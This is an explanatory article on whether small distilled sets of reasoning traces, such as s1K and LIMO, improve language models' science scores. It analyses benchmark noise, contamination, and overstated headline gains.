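# Do Small Sets of Synthetic Reasoning Traces Teach Language Models to Reason Across the Sciences?

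## What small reasoning datasets are and how transfer is measured

A small reasoning dataset is a collection of roughly a thousand problems with long worked solutions, which researchers use to fine-tune a language model. A language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples. In most small reasoning datasets, a stronger model wrote the solutions, so researchers call the data synthetic.

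Interest in these datasets began in early 2025, when s1, with a thousand examples, and LIMO, with 817 mathematics problems, reported large gains. Most of this work uses mathematics because a program can easily check a numerical answer. It is harder to establish whether the gains extend to chemistry, physics and biology. A test score can rise for several reasons, and some of the most popular tests have so few questions that luck can move a score by several points.

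### Traces, teachers and students

A reasoning trace, or long chain of thought, is the written working that a model produces before its answer. It often runs to thousands of words and includes checks, dead ends and restarts. Here is a very short invented trace for the problem of counting the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or by 5:

> There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, so the total is 53. Let me check the method on a smaller range. From 1 to 15 it gives 5 + 3 = 8, but the list is 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 15, which is only 7 numbers. I counted 15 twice, so I need to subtract the multiples of 15. There are six of those up to 100 (15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90), so the answer is 53 − 6 = 47.

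The trace includes the mistake, the small test case that exposed it and the correction, while a textbook would print only the corrected method. A model trained on many such traces tends to produce similar checks.

There is a theoretical reason why writing out intermediate steps helps. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, does a fixed amount of computation for each token, however hard the question. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) defines reasoning as a search through intermediate concepts, in which both the next step and the moment to stop depend on what the search has found so far. A single pass through the network cannot continue such a search for an unlimited number of steps. A model that writes down its partial results can read them back and continue for as long as the problem requires.

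The usual way to make a small reasoning dataset is distillation. Researchers give the problems to a strong model, the teacher, collect its traces and answers, and fine-tune another model, the student, on the text. The method of training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the student learns to predict the teacher's response token by token. For a problem *x* and a response with tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T, SFT minimises the negative log-likelihood

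$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

where θ stands for the student's adjustable parameters and *p*_θ is the probability that the student assigns to the next token, given the problem and the response so far. The sum runs over the response only. The problem statement serves as context, and the student does not train to reproduce it. A token to which the student already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while a token with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so training pushes hardest where the teacher's text surprises the student. One full pass through the data is an epoch, and small datasets usually get several.

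This formula does not account for whether the answer is right, so a fluent trace with a wrong answer trains the student just as effectively as a correct one unless someone filters it out first. The formula also gives a stock phrase such as "let me check" the same weight as the line of algebra that solves the problem. A student can therefore lower its loss considerably by imitating the teacher's style.

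In reinforcement learning (RL) with a correctness reward, the model writes its own attempts at a problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if the answers match and 0 if they do not. Training then raises the probability of the rewarded attempts. This needs no teacher, but the model must solve the problems at least occasionally, since a batch of failures contains nothing to reinforce. SFT can train a student on solutions it would never have found alone, but it does not guarantee that the student learns the method as well as the wording.

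### Style and knowledge in the studies of 2023

The argument that a thousand examples are enough is older than reasoning models. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens. Three quarters of the examples came from web forums and how-to sites, and the researchers wrote most of the rest themselves. They were testing their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training teaches it which format and style to use with people. If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough for that later training.

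Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses with those of other systems on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA as equal to or better than GPT-4 in 43% of cases, and generally preferred it to a copy of the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples. In a side experiment with a smaller model, enlarging the training set up to sixteenfold did not raise ChatGPT's grades for the responses, but more varied prompts and better training responses did. These are judgements of preference, which don't require checking a calculation, so the study is good evidence about style but little evidence about problem solving.

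Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, showed how far human ratings and test scores can diverge. They trained "student" models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's outputs, using up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Crowd workers judged about 70% of the best student's outputs to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on an exam across many academic subjects, a set of factual questions and a set of programming tasks, students trained on broad imitation data scored the same as their base models or lower. One student's explanation of a machine-learning algorithm had the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but was completely wrong.

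In a less-cited experiment from the same study, Gudibande and colleagues trained a student model on some 6,000 synthetic questions and answers that resembled one of the factual tests. Its score on that test rose sharply and approached ChatGPT's. When the training data didn't closely match the test, moving to a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, a 2024 reply to LIMA, reports a small comparison that points the same way. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 did far better on a specific task, such as school mathematics problems, when fine-tuned on a thousand examples of that task than when fine-tuned on LIMA's thousand examples. A thousand examples can thus raise a score that depends on correct answers, at least in the subject they cover.

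The 2023 studies did not test long reasoning traces. Their training responses were mostly chatbot-style answers that left out the working or kept it short. It remained possible that a thousand examples of checking and correcting would teach a procedure useful in any subject. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) offers some support for treating the two cases separately. It compares token patterns and suggests that reasoning ability may be less superficial than earlier findings about chat style implied.

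### Three kinds of gain

Reports of success often merge three claims, though evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. The first is that a student solves harder problems in the subject it trained on. The second is that it improves in a different subject, as when algebra and geometry traces raise a chemistry score. The third is that it improves in a subject about which its base model (the model before the fine-tuning under study) had learned little.

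Gains on harder problems are the easiest to test. The researcher fine-tunes a model on problems up to some level of difficulty, then tests it on harder ones that appear in neither the fine-tuning dataset nor the base model's training data. This test is in-domain because the fine-tuning data covers the subject. Transfer, in the strict sense, means a gain on an out-of-domain test, which covers a subject absent from the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on a dataset that includes a few hundred physics problems therefore cannot demonstrate transfer to physics, even if the dataset's compilers call it a mathematics dataset.

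A gain in an unfamiliar subject is a much stronger result, but a test's label is not enough to establish whether one has occurred. Two biology questions show why. Both are among the worked examples that accompany the prompts on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page, which describes a science test discussed below. In the first, 1 person in 400 has a cancer caused by a recessive gene variant, and the task is to find what share of the population carries the variant without being at risk. Anyone who remembers the Hardy–Weinberg rule can do the rest with school algebra: the variant's frequency is the square root of 1/400, or 0.05, so the share of carriers is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 38 in 400. The second question is which of four proteins is least likely to pass a mutation from a father to his children. Answering it requires knowing which protein's gene is in the mitochondria, which children inherit from their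 mothers. Careful checking can correct an error in the first calculation, but it can't supply a gene's location if the model didn't learn it in pretraining.

A student model trained on mathematics could therefore gain several points in "biology" by making fewer slips on questions of the Hardy–Weinberg type. This would be real and useful transfer. It would also be compatible with the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, under which fine-tuning can bring out knowledge the model already has but should produce little or no gain where that knowledge is missing.

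One way to test the difference is to sample many attempts at each problem. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is. If a base model solves a problem with probability 0.1 on each independent attempt, its pass@16 is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, about 81%. Fine-tuning that raises pass@1 on that problem from 10% to 60% makes the model much more reliable at something it could already do. This method fails on multiple-choice tests because blind guessing among four options gives a pass@16 of 99%.

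Fine-tuning can also raise a model's score by teaching it the answer format rather than improving its reasoning. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own evaluations, found that three older models scored between 13% and 15% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing should give 25%, because they got no credit for answers that weren't in the required form. Fine-tuning that only taught such a model to finish with a letter would raise its score by about ten points without improving its grasp of science. A fair comparison needs the same prompt and length limit for the base model and the student, and a base score that shows the base model can at least follow the instructions. Settings also matter for strong models. Epoch AI measured 55% on the same test for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet whose developer had claimed 65%, and attributed the gap to differences in evaluation settings.

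### The tests and how hard they still are

Four tests recur in this literature. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a yearly school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a guess is rarely correct. Each year's 30 problems serve as a test, named by year (AIME24, AIME25). MATH500 consists of 500 problems from an older collection of competition mathematics that includes algebra, geometry and number theory.

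Leading models have little room left to improve on either AIME25 or MATH500. The *AI model leaderboard* from There's AI For That lists a score of 100% on AIME25 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking, which was already an old model by late 2026. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 99.8% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a separate and harder contest. Epoch AI described even the hardest level of MATH500's parent collection as reaching saturation, and warned that many models had trained on mathematical material that may overlap with that collection.

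GPQA Diamond, the usual test of science, has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Its makers kept a question only if expert validators answered it correctly and at most one of three skilled non-experts did. According to LLM Reference's *GPQA* page, Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached 96.4% in Epoch AI's runs in October 2026, getting about seven questions wrong. Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, reports a top score of 96.3%, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

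The student models in small-data studies start far below this. GPT-4o, a leading general model in 2024, scored 54% on Vals AI's version of GPQA Diamond, and a student in that range has plenty of room to improve. Newer base models have less. Qwen 3.8 27B, a model of a size that researchers often fine-tune, scored 88.9%, so any gain from further training would have to come from the 22 questions it missed.

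Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is the hardest of the four. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected questions from nearly a thousand experts, tested them on several leading models, and discarded those the models could answer. About 13,000 questions passed this step, out of more than 70,000 logged attempts, and expert reviewers cut them to 2,500 in over a hundred subjects. Roughly a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest require an exact short answer. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% at the start of 2025. The best score had reached 38.3% by January 2026, according to an article from the University of Sydney (2026). In June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed scores for Mythos 5 of 59.0% without tools such as web search and 64.5% with them. The top score in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* in August 2026 was 55.5%, measured on the 2,158 questions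 without images.

HLE measures science less directly than its reputation suggests. *ReThinker* (2026), which describes a system for scientific reasoning, counts 976 mathematics questions among those 2,158, or 45%, against about 10% for biology and medicine. A student that improved by ten points in mathematics and not at all elsewhere would gain 4.5 points overall. The organisers also removed questions that the models of the time could solve, so weaker models score close to zero by design. Phan and colleagues caution that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

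Older tests are also more prone to contamination, meaning that test questions or close copies appear in a model's training data. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish two degrees of it. If a model has trained on the test questions themselves, the test measures memory. If it has trained on ten thousand problems of the same type, it may solve the next one by recognizing a familiar pattern, with little of the step-by-step search that the test was meant to elicit. AIME problems become public after every contest, and GPQA dates from 2023, so a base model released later may have trained on either. Fine-tuning may then only make it easier for the model to retrieve what it has stored.

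### How much noise a score carries

A score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random draw from a much larger set that the test-makers could have written. This is the right way to think about transfer, since a claim about chemistry concerns more than the chemistry questions that happen to be in GPQA Diamond. For a model that gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, with one attempt at each, the standard error is

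$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 60% on 198 questions, the standard error is √(0.24/198) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 53% to 67%. For a score of 50% on the 30 problems of one AIME, the standard error is √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, and the interval is 32% to 68%. The table applies the formula to all four tests.

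| Test | Questions | Value of one question (points) | Standard error at 50% (points) | Standard error at 90% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 3.3 | 9.1 | 5.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| HLE, text-only | 2,158 | 0.05 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

Splitting a test by subject increases the standard error. A third of GPQA Diamond is 66 questions, and a score of 60% on those has a standard error of 6 points. One run of this test is therefore usually very weak evidence that a student model improved in physics but not in chemistry.

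Researchers often respond by running each question many times and averaging. This helps only in part, because the noise has two sources. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and the test contains one particular selection of questions. Let *x* be a model's true chance of success on a question. Then with *K* attempts per question the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{E[x(1-x)]}{K}\right)$$

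More attempts per question shrink the second term but do not change the first. Miller considers a case where the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(*x*) is 1/12 and the average of *x*(1 − *x*) is 1/6. Two attempts per question remove a third of the variance, four remove half, and an unlimited number would remove only two thirds. With the same spread on the 30 AIME problems, sixteen attempts per question would reduce the standard error from 9.1 points to 5.6, and no number of attempts would reduce it below 5.3.

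Single runs are unreliable on so few problems. From the same numbers, the difference between two runs of one unchanged model on those 30 problems would have a standard deviation of about 10.5 points, or three problems. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, likewise warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

Epoch AI runs most models sixteen times on GPQA Diamond. LLM Reference lists its result for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as 93.1% with a standard error of 1.5 points. A single run at that score would have a standard error of 1.8 points, so the repeated runs reduced it only slightly. Treating the sixteen runs as 3,168 separate questions would give 0.45 points, making the measurement seem more than three times as precise as it was. Such underestimates seem to be common. *A Calibrated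 Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

Comparing two models question by question recovers much of the lost precision. A student and its base model mostly get the same questions right and the same ones wrong, so if a test happens to have harder questions, both scores fall and the difference between them changes less. In Miller's formula, the variance of the paired difference equals the unpaired variance minus 2Cov(*x*_A, *x*_B)/*n*, where the covariance measures how much the two models' scores rise and fall together across questions.

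Suppose a base model answers 99 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions correctly and the student answers 115, a gain of 8.1 points. Calculated from the two averages alone, the standard error of the difference is 5.0 points, so the gain is 1.6 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Now suppose the student correctly answered 28 questions that the base model missed, missed 12 that the base model answered correctly, and matched it on the other 158. The standard error calculated from these differences is 3.1 points, so the same gain is 2.6 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. This calculation requires the results for each question, so readers of a paper that reports only the two averages have to use the larger standard error.

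All of these formulas treat the trained student as fixed. Training on a different thousand problems, different traces from the same teacher or a different random ordering of the data would produce a somewhat different student, with a different score. Researchers have to repeat the training to measure this variation, so a study that trains one student per dataset provides no estimate of it.

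## s1 and its thousand examples, January 2025

s1 is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. s1K is the set of a thousand questions and traces on which it trained. OpenAI's o1 had shown that a model can answer more questions correctly if it writes more before answering, but OpenAI disclosed little about its method except that it involved large-scale reinforcement learning. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, looked for the simplest way to get the same effect. Others were trying with RL or with tens of thousands of distilled examples. s1 needed only a thousand to overtake an early version of o1 on competition mathematics, and its score on GPQA Diamond rose too.

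### From 59,029 questions to 1,000

Muennighoff and colleagues first pooled 59,029 questions from 16 sources. More than half (30,660) were mathematics problems from NuminaMATH, a collection gathered from websites. OlympicArena contributed 4,250 olympiad questions in seven subjects, including biology, chemistry and physics. The team also compiled 182 questions from Stanford's qualifying exams for doctoral students in statistics and 23 brain-teasers of the kind that trading firms use in job interviews. Google's Gemini Flash Thinking, the teacher, then generated a trace and an answer for every question.

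The team cut the pool in three stages, starting with quality. They first removed questions for which the call to a model had failed, leaving 54,116, and then those with formatting faults, such as references to missing images, leaving 51,581.

The second stage filtered for difficulty. Two Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, attempted each question, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their attempts with the reference solution. A question stayed only if both models failed, which left 24,496. The team later fine-tuned the larger model, so the filter kept only questions that this model had already got wrong once.

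The last stage selected for variety. Claude sorted the questions by subject using the Mathematics Subject Classification, which indexes mathematical research but also has headings for fields such as mechanics and biology. A program then picked a subject at random, with equal odds for each, and drew one question from it, favoring those with longer traces. It repeated this until it had 1,000 questions across 50 subjects. The team had reserved 384 of the 1,000 places for questions from datasets it considered good enough to need no further filtering.

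The pool was mostly mathematics, so giving every area equal odds raised the share of smaller subjects, including the sciences. Within each science, the preference for long traces probably favoured questions that need a long calculation over those that need an obscure fact. The finished set has 4.7 million tokens, or about 4,700 per example. LIMA's thousand examples had 750,000 tokens in total, so s1K is small only in its number of examples.

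Claude graded only 53.6% of the traces as correct, and Muennighoff and colleagues kept the rest because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning. They infer from the good results that this kind of fine-tuning teaches patterns of reasoning more than correct answers. That fits the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, but it is an inference from one dataset. A direct test would compare a thousand correct traces with a thousand incorrect ones on the same questions. A trace with a wrong answer can also contain several pages of sound work before an error in its last few lines, so the student model can still learn correct reasoning from it.

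### Training and budget forcing

Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, about 7 processor-hours. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394.

The second part of the method, budget forcing, involves no training. A reasoning model writes its trace, then a special marker that closes the trace, then its answer. To shorten a trace, the program running the model inserts the closing marker early, and the model has to answer from the reasoning it has written so far. To lengthen one, the program replaces the model's closing marker with the word "Wait". In one example, s1 counted the letter r in "raspberry" and got two. After the program replaced the closing marker with "Wait", the model reread the question, counted again and got three. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison pointed out that Theia Vogel had described the same trick a few weeks earlier.

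Budget forcing raised s1's AIME24 score from 50.0% to 56.7%, which is two more problems out of 30. The higher figure is the best of five settings the team tried on the test itself, so it probably overstates the method's benefit a little. The gains levelled off by the sixth time the program blocked the marker. Blocking it too often sent the model into repetitive loops, and the context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) also limits the method.

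In a side experiment, Muennighoff and colleagues sampled s1's responses repeatedly until the trace came in under a chosen length, and accuracy fell as they raised the limit. They suggest that the model tends to produce short traces when it is on the right track from the start, while long traces often contain mistakes and backtracking. Forcing a model to continue can still help it on a given problem, even if its longer unforced attempts are more often wrong.

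### Gains in mathematics and in science

The team tested the original Qwen model and s1 on the same three tests. The table also includes OpenAI's reported scores for o1-preview, the early version of o1.

| Model | AIME24 (%) | MATH500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 without budget forcing | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with budget forcing | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
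| o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |

On GPQA Diamond, the original model answered 97 of the 198 questions correctly. s1 answered 112, or 118 with budget forcing. The standard error of each gain, calculated from the averages alone, is about 5 percentage points. The 7.6-point gain from training is therefore 1.5 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of about 2, while the combined gain of 10.6 points is 2.1, just above it. Comparing the models question by question would probably reduce the standard errors. The combined gain is probably real, but its 95% interval runs from about 1 point to 20.

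The MATH500 result is the most secure in the table. Training alone added 8.6 points, which is more than four standard errors because the test has 500 questions. The AIME24 gain is larger in percentage points, but without budget forcing it is seven problems, just under two standard errors.

With budget forcing, s1 scored 12 points higher than o1-preview in math, on AIME24, but almost 14 points lower in science, on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 62.1% on GPQA Diamond, so more data of the same general kind did not obviously close the gap in science.

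Muennighoff and colleagues also tested whether the original Qwen model could match s1 through majority voting. They sampled up to 64 answers per question and took the most common one, but the model still fell short of s1, so voting did not replace fine-tuning. This does not establish that s1 solves problems the original model could not. A correct answer that appears in only five of 64 attempts can lose a majority vote, whereas pass@k would count the problem as solved if any of the k sampled answers were correct.

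### What careful selection achieved

The researchers next tested whether the three-stage selection mattered. They trained four more students: one on a random thousand examples from the pool, one on a thousand spread evenly across subjects regardless of difficulty, one on the thousand with the longest traces, and one on all 59,000. The table gives each student's score and, in brackets, the 95% confidence interval for its difference from s1K. The researchers capped every model's trace at about 30,000 tokens in this comparison, so s1K's scores differ slightly from those above.

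| Training set | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1,000 | 36.7 (−26.7 to −3.3) | 90.6 (−4.8 to 0.0) | 52.0 (−12.6 to 2.5) |
| Even across subjects | 26.7 (−40.0 to −10.0) | 91.2 (−4.0 to 0.2) | 54.6 (−10.1 to 5.1) |
| Longest traces | 33.3 (−36.7 to 0.0) | 90.4 (−5.0 to −0.2) | 59.6 (−5.1 to 10.1) |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 (−13.3 to 20.0) | 92.8 (−2.6 to 2.2) | 58.1 (−6.6 to 8.6) |
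| s1K | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |

In mathematics the evidence favours careful selection. All three alternative sets of a thousand examples scored below s1K on both tests. Of the six intervals for these differences, three lie entirely below zero and two more end exactly at zero. The model trained on examples spread evenly across subjects did no better on AIME24 than the original Qwen model.

On GPQA Diamond, every interval includes zero. Muennighoff and colleagues describe the random set as much worse on all the tests, but in science the data are compatible with anything from a 12.6-point disadvantage to a 2.5-point advantage. They also credit the longest traces with a significant boost on GPQA, yet the student trained on those traces answered only four more questions correctly than the one trained on s1K. The intervals are about 15 points wide, so these results could easily hide a real five-point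 benefit. The experiment supports careful selection for competition mathematics but doesn't settle whether selection helps in science.

The team calculated the intervals by resampling the test questions 10,000 times. Each row describes a single student, so the intervals don't include the variation between training runs or, for the random set, between different random samples of a thousand examples.

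### How much science s1K contains

s1K contains a good deal of science, so s1's GPQA score is not evidence of transfer in the strict sense. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reprints the table of its contents. There are 41 questions under biology, 32 under quantum theory, 23 under electrodynamics, 19 each under mechanics and thermodynamics, and 16 under astronomy. These add up to 150. Five more areas, such as fluid mechanics and geophysics, have at most 16 questions each. The natural sciences therefore make up between 15% and 23% of s1K. No area is called chemistry, because the classification comes from mathematics, so any chemistry questions must be under other headings.

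One of the GPQA questions that s1 answered correctly shows how close the training subjects and the test can be. It asks for the energy levels of a quantum particle of mass *m* moving in two dimensions, where the potential is

$$V(r,\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}kr^2 + \tfrac{3}{2}kr^2\cos^2\theta$$

With *x* = *r* cos θ, this becomes 2*kx*² + ½*ky*², which describes two independent oscillators, one with twice the frequency of the other. The textbook formula for an oscillator's energy then gives

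$$E = \hbar\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}}\left(2n_x + n_y + \tfrac{3}{2}\right)$$

where *n*ₓ and *n*ᵧ are whole numbers from 0 upwards. As with the Hardy–Weinberg question, a model needs to remember one standard result and then do some algebra, so practice in mathematics should help. s1's trace started out in polar coordinates, despite a hint in the question to avoid them, and still reached the right formula. But s1 had also trained on 32 questions in quantum theory.

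The original pool was even closer to the test, since it included 348 questions from GPQA itself, according to *Continually self-improving AI*. GPQA's largest version has 546 questions, 198 of them in Diamond, so the pool seems to have included all the others. The team removed any training example that shared a run of eight consecutive words or tokens with a test question. That filter catches copies, but it is not designed to catch a different question by the same expert on the same topic in the same format. The student trained on the whole pool had therefore already seen GPQA's style of question, and the GPQA questions that passed the difficulty filter were eligible for s1K.

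GPQA Diamond was thus an in-domain test for s1. Its gain there shows that a thousand mixed examples can improve a model's answers to hard science questions when some of the examples are about science. How much of the gain came from the mathematics is unknown, because none of the team's four alternative training sets was s1K without its science questions.

### s1.1 and a model with more scientific knowledge

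The team soon replaced the teacher model with DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and used it to collect new traces for the same thousand questions. In the new dataset, s1K-1.1, the share of traces with a correct answer rose from 53.6% to 63.0%. The resulting student, s1.1, scored 63.6% on GPQA Diamond, with eight more correct answers than s1. That gain is less than one standard error when calculated from the averages, so it is only weak evidence that the new teacher helped with science. Budget forcing added less to s1.1 than to s1. Muennighoff and colleagues explain that s1.1's training traces were longer and already full of the word "Wait", so the model backtracked without prompting.

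All of these students started from Qwen models. In *OmniScience*, Prabhakar, Islam and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on s1K-1.1 instead, and varied how much scientific text it was trained on beforehand. Most of the team worked at the battery company SES AI. They first continued Llama's pretraining on 35 billion tokens of scientific papers and textbooks, which took six days on 128 H100 processors. They then fine-tuned it on 250,000 instructions and responses to make a chat model, and finally on s1K-1.1 for five epochs.

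The finished model scored 72% on GPQA Diamond. When Prabhakar and colleagues skipped the first two stages and fine-tuned plain Llama on s1K-1.1, it scored 58%, a difference of about three standard errors. A version trained on the scientific text but not the 250,000 instructions also scored 72%, so the scientific text seems to account for the difference. With the same thousand traces, the model scored much higher when it had first been trained on more science, as one would expect if the traces mainly help a model use what it has already learned.

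These results do not show how much the traces themselves added, because the comparison covers only models already fine-tuned on s1K-1.1. Measuring that would require GPQA scores for the science-trained model before this fine-tuning. The extra science training alone may have produced most of the 72%.

Prabhakar and colleagues report scores on battery reasoning questions before and after fine-tuning on s1K-1.1. Plain Llama improved from 66% to 78%, and the science-trained chat model from 73% to 82%. The second gain is more informative because the chat model could already present an answer. Battery chemistry is not among s1K's subject areas, so this is the closest the early work on s1K comes to a transfer result. However, the company compiled the benchmark itself, and s1K-1.1 contains related material, such as thermodynamics and electrodynamics.

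One of the model's published answers shows that a reasoning trace can sound careful and still contain a basic error. The question gives the energy density of a battery whose anode is 12% silicon, 600 watt-hours per litre, and asks for the values with 30% silicon and with pure silicon. The model answers 294 and 3,050, which would mean that adding silicon first halves the energy density and then raises it tenfold. In the trace, the model writes down a product that includes the battery's voltage, 3.7, but drops that factor in the next step. Its own figures, 5,622.72 watt-hours in 5.1352 litres, give about 1,095. The trace contains repeated uses of "wait", questions about its assumptions and warnings that the results are probably too high, but the model never identifies the missing factor.

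## LIMO and its 817 mathematics problems, February 2025

LIMO, short for "Less Is More for Reasoning", is a set of 817 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. The model trained on them has the same name. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University released both within a week of s1 and used the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Unlike s1K, their dataset contained no science questions, so a gain on a science test would count as transfer in the strict sense. The model's score on GPQA Diamond rose by almost 19 points.

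The project page, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), lists two versions. LIMO-v1, from February 2025, has the 817 examples, and LIMO-v2, from July, has 800. The model trained on LIMO-v2 scored 63.3% on AIME24, up from 57.1% for v1, and 70.7% on GPQA Diamond, up from 66.7%. The GPQA difference is eight questions, less than one standard error.

### The LIMO hypothesis

The team hypothesizes that a few carefully designed demonstrations are enough to bring out sophisticated reasoning in a model that already acquired thorough knowledge of the subject in pretraining. The number of examples needed would then depend less on how hard the task is than on how complete the model's knowledge is and how well the examples serve as "cognitive templates" for using it. LIMA had made a similar argument about the style of chat responses, and LIMO extends it to problems with right and wrong answers. If a template for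 using knowledge works in any subject, mathematics traces should also raise a model's science scores, but only on questions whose facts it has already learned.

The team's explanation is hard to test because they had no independent measure of how complete a model's knowledge is. Whether fine-tuning works or fails, one can explain the result afterward by concluding that the model had or lacked the knowledge. A real test needs base models that differ in what they learned, and the team made one such comparison, between two generations of Qwen.

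### How the team chose problems and solutions

For LIMO-v1, the team started with tens of millions of problems and discarded those that a small mathematics model solved within a few attempts. Stronger reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, then tried the rest repeatedly, and the team kept the problems they usually failed. For LIMO-v2, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters attempted each problem 32 times, and the team kept the 2,125 problems that it solved one to three times. Requiring at least one success is a useful safeguard, because a problem that every model fails may have a wrong reference answer.

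The solutions came largely from reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. For LIMO-v1, the researchers read and compared the solutions, preferring those that were well organised, explained the difficult steps and checked intermediate results. For LIMO-v2, they used a program to score each solution. Length counted for 30% of the score, checking words such as "verify" for 20%, tentative words such as "perhaps" for 25%, and connecting words such as "therefore" for 25%. They then ranked the problems by the score of their best solution and kept the top 800.

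These counts measure how a solution is written. A solution with a poor argument could score well on all four, so the main protection against bad reasoning was the requirement that the final answer be correct.

### Results and the headline figure

The team compared LIMO-v1 with the base model and with two other models trained from the same base. One was trained on 100,000 problems and their mostly short solutions from NuminaMath, the collection that supplied half of s1's pool. The other was trained on OpenThoughts-114k, a set of 114,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces. All scores are percentages.

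| Test | Content | Base model | NuminaMath | OpenThoughts | LIMO-v1 | LIMO-v1's gain over base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | American competition | 16.5 | 6.5 | 50.2 | 57.1 | 40.6 |
| MATH500 | Competition problems | 79.4 | 59.2 | 80.6 | 94.8 | 15.4 |
| AMC23 | American competition, easier than AIME | 64.0 | 40.6 | 80.5 | 92.0 | 28.0 |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad mathematics | 45.3 | 36.7 | 56.3 | 66.8 | 21.5 |
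| CHMath | Chinese school competition | 27.3 | 11.2 | 74.1 | 75.4 | 48.1 |
| Gaokao | Chinese university entrance exam, mathematics | 72.1 | 49.4 | 63.2 | 81.0 | 8.9 |
| Kaoyan | Chinese graduate entrance exam, mathematics | 48.2 | 32.7 | 54.7 | 73.4 | 25.2 |
| GradeSchool | Elementary mathematics in Chinese | 56.7 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 76.2 | 19.5 |
| Minerva | Undergraduate science and mathematics | 41.2 | 24.6 | 41.1 | 44.9 | 3.7 |
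| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 48.0 | 25.8 | 42.9 | 66.7 | 18.7 |
| Average | | 49.9 | 32.3 | 58.3 | 72.8 | 22.9 |

The team's headline claim was a "40.5% absolute improvement", the gap between LIMO-v1's average of 72.8 and the NuminaMath student's 32.3. But that student had become 17.6 points worse than the base model, and its decline accounts for 17.6 of the 40.5 points. LIMO-v1's gain over the base model accounts for the other 22.9. On GPQA Diamond, the NuminaMath student scored 25.8%, about what guessing would give. The headline figure for LIMO-v2, 45.8 points, has the same flaw. It compares an average of 78.1 with the same 32.3, while the gain over the base model is 28.2 points.

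Even the gain over the base model depends on the testing method. Muennighoff and colleagues had measured 26.7% on AIME24 for the same unmodified Qwen model, ten points more than the LIMO team measured. On GPQA Diamond, the two teams' scores for the model differed by only one point.

### Sorting the "out-of-domain" tests by subject

The team classed AIME24, MATH500 and AMC23 as in-domain and the other seven tests as out-of-domain, but five of those seven are also mathematics tests. OlympiadBench differs from the training data mainly in the source of its problems. The other four, CHMath, Gaokao, Kaoyan and GradeSchool, are in Chinese, and none of LIMO's problems are. Gains on these four show that the training's effect carried over to another language, but they are not evidence about chemistry or biology.

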